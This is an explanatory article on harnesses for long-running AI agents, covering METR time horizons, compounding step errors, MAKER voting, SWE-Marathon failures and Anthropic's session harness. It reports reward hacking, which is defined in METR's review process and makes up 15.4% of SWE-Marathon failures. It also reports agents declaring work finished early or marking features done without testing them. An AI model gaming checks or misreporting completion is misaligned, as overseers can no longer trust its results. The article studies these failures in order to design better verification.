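# Scaffolding, verification and context management in long-running AI agents

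## What an agent consists of, and what makes a task long

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program, the harness, that gives the model tools, selects the text it receives and calls it repeatedly until the job ends. A newer or cheaper model often matches the leading one on short tests within months. But on a job that would take a skilled person a day, the same model may succeed in one harness and fail in another, so ability at long tasks seems to depend on more than the model.

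### The parts and the loop

The model reads and writes text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. The model retains nothing between calls, so *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) describes it as "stateless". Anything an agent appears to remember is text that the harness stored and included in a later call.

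A small example shows how the parts of an agent work together. An online shop should charge no postage on orders of 50 euros or more, but it charges postage when the order is exactly 50 euros. A programmer types a request to fix this.

The harness first builds a prompt from a set of standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the programmer's request. In this example there are three tools, which read a file, edit a file and run a command. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and the details it needs. The first call is to read the file with the postage rules. The model can't open files itself, so the harness opens the file, appends its contents to the history and calls the model again with the whole history. The model then returns an edit that changes "more than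 50" to "at least 50". The harness makes the change and appends a confirmation. Next, the model calls the command tool to run the shop's tests. One fails because a second file contains a copy of the old rule, and the harness appends the error message. The model's next three calls read that file, edit it and rerun the tests, which now pass. Finally, the model writes a reply with no tool call. Harnesses commonly stop when they receive such a reply, and they also stop when a run reaches a cap on steps, tokens or time.

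The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including every output and result. The shop's tests acted as the verifier, which is anything that checks whether work is correct, including a proof checker, a second model or a person. Verifiers make mistakes, and accepting incorrect work is called a false pass. The broken program would have received a false pass if no test had tried an order of exactly 50 euros.

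In this run, the model's outputs determined which file to open, what to change, when to test and when to call the job done. *What is a Harness?* (2026), by Earendil, the company behind the popular minimal harness Pi, similarly says that a harness usually offers tools and leaves when and how to use them to the model. The developers of the harness in this run had already made choices that are easier to overlook: which tools existed, how much of a long error message reached the model, which commands needed a person's permission, and whether a claim of success ended the run or triggered another check.

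*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. It divides the harness into six components. In the postage example, the observation interface brings in the file contents and error messages, the context manager assembles the history for each call, and the control loop keeps calling the model. The action interface carries out the edits, the state and artifact store holds the edited files, and the verification and governance layer contains the tests.

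A simple version of all this takes little code. Grootendorst's teaching harness, TinyAgent, has about 600 lines, though production harnesses are much larger. Grootendorst also argues that the same model in four open-source harnesses makes four completely different agents, and that the harness arguably influences the output as much as the model does, perhaps more. Grootendorst bases this on reading the harnesses' source code, which shows how much the designs differ. Measuring how much those differences affect success requires controlled experiments.

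### What "long" means

People measure the length of a task in at least three ways: by the time a skilled person would need, by the number of steps an agent takes, and by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. The postage bug might take a programmer twenty minutes, and it took the agent seven calls to the model, but there is no fixed ratio between minutes and calls. The evaluation nonprofit METR reports on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is largely because agents take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

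The total number of tokens a model reads grows faster than the number of steps, because a simple harness resends the whole history with each call. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together total about ten million. Token counts can therefore be very large, but they are a weak measure of difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the newsletter Latent.Space, reports that OpenAI's model of that name stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread, but that figure doesn't measure how long a person would have needed for the same work.

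Human time also needs care as a measure of task length. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems solved in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A manager could hand the problems to a thousand people, or to a thousand parallel copies of a model, and nobody would need to know what anyone else had done. A failure on one problem would not affect the other 999. METR treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way, although the text would come to about 13 million tokens.

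METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. The task is long because its steps depend on one another. The agent has to carry information forward, and an early mistake can spoil the work that builds on it. A model that keeps nothing between calls can use an earlier result only if the harness supplies it.

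### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of task length for AI agents is the 50% time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the procedure that METR used until the autumn of 2026. It had 228 tasks, broadly from software engineering, each with an automatic scorer. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times (for times of one hour and four hours, that gives two hours). For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, METR used an expert's estimate. The professionals were as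 new to each task as the agents were, so a two-hour task on this scale is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably need less time.

METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness for it, and then runs it six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade without doing the intended work. The result applies to the model together with the harness METR chose, even though the charts show only the model's name.

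The last stage is a curve. If *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task of human length *t*, METR's original method assumes that

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β log₂ *t*

and estimates α and β separately for each agent. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Every doubling of task length lowers it by β, so the curve of *p* against length is a falling S. The 50% horizon is the length at which the left side equals zero, *t* = 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are four to one. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and, for illustration, a β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon comes out at about 24 minutes, and on an eight-hour task its chance of success is about 23%. A headline horizon of two hours can thus go with reliable work only on much shorter tasks.

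The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the log of human time, and their model predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in log time elsewhere. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

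METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. By March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. The suite had few long tasks, and their human times were guesses more often than those of shorter tasks. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

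On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which uses a harder suite with far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour ceiling therefore applies only to the old suite. However, the human times involve more guesswork in the new suite, because most of them are estimates.

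The trend in time horizons deserves more confidence than any single horizon estimate, because uncertainty in human times affects it less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong under the pen name ErnestScribbler, carried that uncertainty through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate could become 17 hours or 92.

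A bigger doubt is that METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs are messier. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations in the November tests, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The newest models came closer than those of a year before. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

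The investor Ramez Naam estimated the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare an extrapolation from other benchmarks with company data on different work. But they do suggest that a week-long horizon on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how much of an employee's week an agent can take over.

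### Benchmarks and the claims to test

Most comparisons between agents use simpler scores than a time horizon. SWE-bench gives an agent the code of a real open-source project and a report of a problem in it, then runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. Terminal-Bench sets tasks in a command-line environment, such as building a program or configuring a server, and checks the state of the machine afterwards. A score on one version of a benchmark does not predict a score on another. OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, already gives results for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

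The usual measure on such tests is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. An agent that tries 100 tasks once each and solves 60 has a pass@1 of 60%. As METR's GPT-5 example shows, this could describe an agent that always solves the same 60 tasks or one that has a 60% chance on each. The difference is large for someone handing over a day's work, because only the first agent's failures would be predictable.

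The puzzle about short tests and day-long jobs contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that skill at short tasks spreads fast from model to model, which one can check by timing how long other models take to match the leader's scores. The second is that reliability on long tasks is a property of the whole system of model, harness, verifier and context. Testing this requires holding the model fixed and changing the rest. The third, and boldest, is that good scaffolding, the work of building the harness and what surrounds it, is scarce and lasting. This does not follow from the other two, because a harness could make a great difference to results and still be copied by a competitor in a week or become unnecessary with the next model.

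## How errors accumulate over a long task

Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how quickly small error rates lower the chance of success on a task of dependent steps, but experiments have found cases where that estimate is wrong.

### The simplest model

Suppose an agent carries out every step correctly with the same probability *p*, its step accuracy. Suppose also that steps succeed or fail independently, and that one wrong step ruins the task because nobody repairs it. The chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is then *p*^*t*. To find the length *H* at which success falls to some level *s*, set *p*^*H* = *s* and take logarithms:

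*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At a step accuracy of 99%, an agent's chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes about 693 steps, ten times as many, but a test made of single steps would barely show this difference. When accuracy is this high, the number of steps at which success falls to 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. The exponential growth in METR's time horizons is compatible with shrinking gains in step accuracy.

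Under this model, the number of steps an agent can complete falls sharply as the required success rate rises above 50%. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete only 22 steps if it must succeed 80% of the time, and one step if it must succeed 99% of the time.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. If a check after every step catches nine errors in ten and the agent repairs them, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error. That raises the length to about 693 steps, the same as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. If each check costs as much as a step, the agent can go ten times as far at twice the cost per step. The length falls to about 350 steps if the check misses two errors in ten, or if it misses only one but leads the agent to spoil one correct step in every 1,000.

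### Testing the model on a running sum

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The list supplied all the knowledge the task required and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so any error had to come from execution.

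Sinha and colleagues first ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above 95%, so its accuracy on individual turns had fallen. They scored each turn against the total the model had last reported, so the drop was not just the effect of carrying a wrong total forward.

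The decline might come from the growing amount of text in the context window, or from the model's own earlier mistakes, which are part of that text. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, because another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors.

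Larger models handled long histories better, but earlier errors still affected them. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a history without errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Reasoning before each answer removed this self-conditioning, at least in Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to reach correct answers instead of continuing a pattern, or it may have helped that the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so that each turn began almost afresh. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

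Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave each model the words in a single batch and looked for the longest batch it summed correctly at least 80% of the time. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

It is harder to say how much self-conditioning matters in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar happened in about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They add that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on such tasks. All the models they tested have since been superseded, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current models.

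A newer experiment suggests that reasoning does not remove the effect of length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had models compute a chain of numbers, getting each from the last by one multiplication and one addition. The short version of every problem was the first half of the long version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 72% when another 24 steps followed. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell even more, by 31.5 percentage points, when Zhao doubled the chain from 48 steps to 96.

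Longer lists of numbers in the prompt contributed the most to the effect in both models, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to the level of the short version. Both models are small and date from 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current frontier models.

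### Whether the failure rate is constant

The *p*^*t* model has a counterpart for tasks measured in human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If this failure rate, called the hazard in survival analysis, is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

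Under Ord's proposal of a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the measured 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. Ord also judged that the constant-hazard curve, which has one parameter fewer, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Ord based this judgment on comparing the curves on a chart, and asked for a proper statistical test.

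People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern in METR's data. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the chart might combine results from people of different ability.

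Mixing tasks of different difficulty is also a problem, as Ord acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half the tasks in a suite and 95% on the other half. Its average success rate is 67% at 20 steps. If the failure rate were constant, success would fall to 13% at 100 steps, but it is actually 46%. By then the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks and its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones, so the average curve flattens even though no task became easier along the way.

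METR's data seem to mix tasks that an agent nearly always solves with tasks it nearly always fails, since the GPT-5 agent had many all-or-nothing results near its horizon. Zhao cites a related count by Nguyen and Fithian, in which all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Repeated attempts therefore help less than the simple model implies. A second try would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 75% if it had a 50% chance on every task, but would add nothing if it always solved the same half.

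Later work, which Zhao reviews, moved away from assuming a constant hazard. In 2026, Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra parameter, the shape, which equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is below 1 when the hazard falls during a task. The shape was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then dropped the half-life hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard declines during a task.

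Zhao argues that a time-horizon curve contains no information about how any one task unfolds, because it compares different tasks. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mix of tasks with different but constant hazards (the rate of failure at each moment, given no failure so far) can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mix in which every task's hazard rises.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, since they share that task's difficulty. Zhao used them and found no evidence of falling hazards in METR's data and some evidence of rising ones. With runs from separate batches, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models in METR's older dataset and three of five in the newer one. But when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that people had timed, none of ten frontier models showed a clear rise.

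Even the evidence for rising hazards depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. The number-chain experiment shows that this can be false. An agent may fail at long tasks because errors become more likely as it works, or because long tasks are harder from the start, for instance because there is more to read. Final pass/fail results usually can't distinguish these explanations. Zhao suggests that benchmarks also record whether the work is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

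*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured how success declines as tasks get longer, using ten open-weight models and 396 tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times in each of two harnesses. In the simpler harness, average pass@1 was 76% on the shortest group of tasks and 60%, 51% and 52% on the successively longer groups.

Khanal and colleagues also calculated a graceful degradation score, which gives partial credit for completed subtasks. From the shortest tasks to the longest, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. They found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of steps, which the *p*^*t* model uses, seems to explain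 these results better than the time a person would take.

One of their weaker conclusions is that reliability falls faster than *p*^*t* predicts. They test this by raising a model's success rate on short tasks to the fourth power to predict its rate on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. Qwen3 30B reached only 22% against a predicted 33%. But by the same calculation eight of the ten models beat the prediction, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model reached 63% against a predicted 30%. For most models, reliability fell more slowly than *p*^*t* predicts, as one would expect from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

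Their variance amplification factor, which compares the spread of results on long and short tasks, also adds little information beyond the success rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the success rate. MiniMax M2.5's drop from 94% to 83% would by itself raise the variance by a factor of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

### One step per call, with a vote

If a longer context and a record of mistakes both make the next error more likely, one remedy is to give every step to a fresh model call that sees neither. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this remedy in a system called MAKER and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.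 With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost never with many more.

In MAKER, each call receives a description of the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next call. The system samples answers for the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that the correct answer wins is

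1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

as long as *p* is above one half. A model with a step accuracy of 99.9% has practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle if the system accepts the first answer each time. With a required lead of two votes, its chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%.

The lead required for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the length of the task. If each call handled several steps, the longer answers would rarely match exactly, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of steps per call.

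Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a model without built-in reasoning, and a required lead of three. The run had no errors in more than a million steps. To choose a model, they had estimated each candidate's error rate on a sample of moves and projected the cost of the full run. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b had the lowest projected cost, but they used gpt-4.1-mini, the cheapest proprietary model, because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the third-party service that hosted gpt-oss-20b. The more expensive reasoning models were not accurate enough to justify their price.

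The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was only partly true. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But over the full puzzle, some moves were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly 10% of answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

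Voting works only if the correct answer to each step is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. This may explain why it barely helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it in the running-sum experiment, on a Gemma3 model that received two words per turn. Without reasoning, the models they tested could hardly do two additions at once, so most of the votes could easily be wrong.

The puzzle is also unusually convenient because its steps are already defined, its whole state fits in a short prompt, and a program can check whether two answers agree. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same one-move-per-call approach on Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with coloured pieces in a single row, which is convenient for the same reasons. Meyerson and colleagues concede that a short ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They supplied the strategy on purpose, to test whether models could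 execute a plan rather than find one.

This method might suit work with a fixed procedure and a compact state, such as posting entries to a ledger. It does not suit debugging a complex system, because nobody can list the steps beforehand, each next step depends on the record of what has already failed, and two correct repairs may share no lines of code.

### Failures on projects that take weeks

*SWE-Marathon* is a benchmark of 20 projects that are hard to split up in this way. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve reproducing existing software, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. Five involve building a working copy of a product like Slack or Excel, five are machine-learning projects, and two are optimisation problems. The agents had two to ten hours, depending on the project.

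Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts per project, for a total of 1,300 attempts. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens and the largest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of this text, and the rest was mostly history that the harness sent again with each call. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were current when the benchmark appeared in June 2026 but now have successors.

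One agent stopped work on the C compiler with 778 of the 780 visible tests passing and got no credit. With such strict scoring, the benchmark resembles the *p*^*t* model, where a single remaining error is enough to fail. The big difference is that these agents had hours to find and repair their mistakes.

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read 746 failed attempts on ten of the projects. They set aside 141 crashes of the test environment and 79 unclear cases, and sorted the remaining 526 by main cause of failure.

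| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted work was broken or wrong | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent's own tests were inadequate | 21 | 4.0% |

These shares depend partly on the sorting rules. Any attempt with a clear sign of cheating counted as reward hacking, whatever else had gone wrong. Nobody compared GPT-5.5's labels with those of a second judge. The ten projects include none of the product copies. Nobody told the agents their time limit, which may have increased the number that ran out of time.

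The categories also don't show when an attempt went wrong. A broken program could result from many small slips or one bad decision. Desai and colleagues describe an agent that misread the layout of a single set of weights early on. As a result, its program worked with the default settings but crashed with others.

Agents' behaviour seems to get worse during long attempts. Some agents repeated the same tool call many times in a row, in one case 877 times. With three of the five main harnesses, the success rate fell steadily as these runs grew longer, and with Claude Code it fell from 42% to 3%. This is only a correlation, since a hard project could cause both the repetition and the failure. Khanal and colleagues' measure for detecting such breakdowns, the meltdown onset point, is triggered by a sudden increase in disorder among the last five tool calls. It would miss an agent stuck in a loop,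 because repeating the same call doesn't increase disorder.

Attempts that used more tokens did not succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked attempts at the same project by tokens used, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

The most common problem was some weakness in the agent's own checking, which GPT-5.5 found in 524 of the 526 failures, although the table lists inadequate testing as the main cause of only 4%. Because this label applies to almost every failure, it can't explain why attempts failed in different ways, but it does suggest that the agents were far from catching nine errors in ten. One agent was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. It ran its own tests, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted the work. The submission failed because the official tests included cases that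 a correct interpreter must reject, and the agent's tests had silently let them through.

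## How a harness keeps an agent working on a long task

Much of a long-task harness guards against failures like those on SWE-Marathon, where agents stopped too early, got stuck in loops or barely checked their work. These safeguards are in the tools, the files that hold the plan and the state of the project, and the rules for stopping, continuing or restarting a run.

### Tools and error messages

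The wording of an error message can determine whether the model's next call succeeds. Suppose the model in the postage example asks to replace "more than 50", and the phrase occurs twice in the file. If the tool returns only "edit failed", the model has to guess the reason and may well send the same call again. If the tool returns the two line numbers and a request for more of the surrounding text, the next call will probably succeed.

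Tools can also return too much output. A test run that prints thousands of lines fills the context window and makes the one line that matters hard to find. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic staff described a remedy in which the model writes a short program that makes a series of tool calls and returns only the end result. But the model never sees the intermediate results, so it can miss an error in one of them.

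Harness designers also choose how much a single call can do. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) quotes official results from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks when it could send several mouse and keyboard actions in one call, and 13.9% when it had to send them one at a time. The difference was only about five tasks, and the average partial score was 49% either way.

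### Anthropic's harness for work across sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with projects too large for one context window, such as building a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat site. The harness used compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary, but agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 still tended to attempt the whole application at once and ran out of context with a feature half built. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as finished without trying them as a user would.

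Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from all the others. In that session, the agent uses the user's request to create a feature list, a progress file, a script that starts the application, and a Git repository, which keeps every saved version of the code. For the chat site, the feature list had more than 200 entries, such as that a user can open a new chat, type a question and see an answer. Each entry contains steps for checking the feature and a field, initially false, that records whether the feature passes.

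The agent begins every later session by reading the progress file and the Git history, starting the application and checking that its basic functions still work. It then picks one feature that doesn't pass yet, builds it, tests it in a browser and sets its field to true. Before the session ends, it saves the code to Git and adds a note to the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time keeps the agent from attempting everything at once. The feature list makes it harder for the agent to declare the project finished too early, because a new session may start with 150 entries still marked false. The opening check catches damage from the previous session before the agent builds on it, and Git lets the agent return to a version that worked. According to AI Engineer, Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON, a strict format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite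 it.

The model still couldn't see the browser's own alert windows through its browser tool, and features that used those windows had more bugs. Anthropic left open whether several specialised agents would do better than one, and whether the method works outside web development. The post describes what its engineers saw but gives no success rates with and without each part of the harness, so it is good evidence that these failures happen but weaker evidence of how much each remedy helps.

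### How plans and saved files fail

In *Anthropic's Agent Harness Design Changed How I Think*, the engineer Ahmed concludes that a harness for long tasks is a set of files rather than orchestration code. If so, the harness depends heavily on those files being correct and still being there when the next session starts.

An agent's plan can leave out the order in which steps have to happen. In *LoopsBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) split 112 programming projects into units with their own tests and used the original code to work out which units depended on others. They then scored how well agents' plans matched these dependencies, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Code scored 0.71 and mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness, scored 0.27. In the more elaborate harnesses, when a plan lacked a dependency, the agent often tried to do work in parallel that had to be done in sequence. The original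 code is only one way to build each project, though, so a plan that differs from it isn't always wrong.

Dividing the work into stages doesn't protect the completed ones. With Claude Code, later changes broke about 7% of the units that had already passed. The agents wrote few tests that could have caught this, and the benchmark didn't show them which units had passed.

Saved state can also disappear. In an early version of the benchmark *Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests whether agents get better at recurring tasks, a harness called prime-agent kept its improvements in storage tied to the current session, so a restart deleted them. The other harnesses kept what they had learned only in the conversation, so restarts and compaction erased that too. The benchmark now starts a new conversation for every task and counts only what a harness has saved to permanent storage.

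### Rules for stopping and resuming

The simplest stopping rule ends the run when the model replies without a tool call, with no separate check that the task is finished. The harness in *AgentGA* (2026) responds to such a reply by checking that every item in the plan is complete and running a final audit. If either check fails, the harness sends the agent back to work. It also saves checkpoints so that an interrupted run can resume where it stopped.

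A harness also needs a way to end a run when the agent hasn't finished the task. In *openJiuwen* (2026), a check after each attempt returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked". The run ends when the check returns anything but "continue", or when it reaches a separate limit on attempts, time or resources. Because the limits are separate from the check, the user can tell whether the agent finished, got stuck or reached a limit, which call for different responses. The check can rely on the agent's own report, on a separate assessment or on both. It can fail by accepting unfinished work or by repeatedly sending the agent back to something it can't do.

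An agent that fails a test doesn't have to try the same thing again. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several options: revise the code, inspect something the code depends on, restore an earlier state, ask for help, or stop. If an agent is stuck in a loop, its harness never forces it to choose among these options.

The crudest way to keep an agent going is the Ralph loop, which the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley described in 2025 and named after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. A single line of shell script repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to a new agent. Each new agent starts with an empty context window but works on the files that earlier agents left behind. *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026), a set of notes on Huntley's post, explains that a person watches how the agent fails and improves the prompt between rounds.

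The name now covers a second method. In Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* plugin, the agent continues until it prints an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a maximum number of rounds. According to Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for agents, the plugin blocks the agent's attempts to exit, so it doesn't need to start a new agent each time. The phrase is weak protection against stopping too early, because a model can print it before the work is done.

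Goal modes keep an explicit objective active during a run. Claude Code's goal mode, for instance, checks a stated condition after every turn. Unlike the Ralph loop, which discards the conversation and keeps only the files, a goal mode keeps the conversation and adds a test for completion.

### What continuation adds

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, gives an agent at least 12 hours per task, during which it can submit work to a hidden judge and use the feedback to improve. One experiment tested whether earlier work helps by comparing one continuous 12-hour run with six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 in the continuous run and 36.1 in the best of the six shorter runs.

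A Ralph loop keeps the files but loses the conversation, so it should show how much of that benefit the files alone can carry. On 14 tasks, Seed compared its standard harness with a goal mode and a Ralph loop, always with 12 hours in total. In the Ralph version, each new agent read and updated a progress file, to which the harness added the judge's feedback. The averages were:

| Model | Standard harness | Goal mode | Ralph loop |
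|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

For GPT-5.5, the three methods score about the same on average but differ on individual tasks. The Ralph loop scored 24 points higher than the standard harness at locating a source of groundwater pollution and 21 points lower at extending a piece of server software. With at most three runs per task, an average difference of less than a point is very weak evidence that one method is better.

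Two of the 14 tasks account for over four fifths of GPT-5.4's larger gain of 5.7 points from the goal mode. Without them the gain is about one point. Seed presents the experiment as a supplementary check, which seems right.

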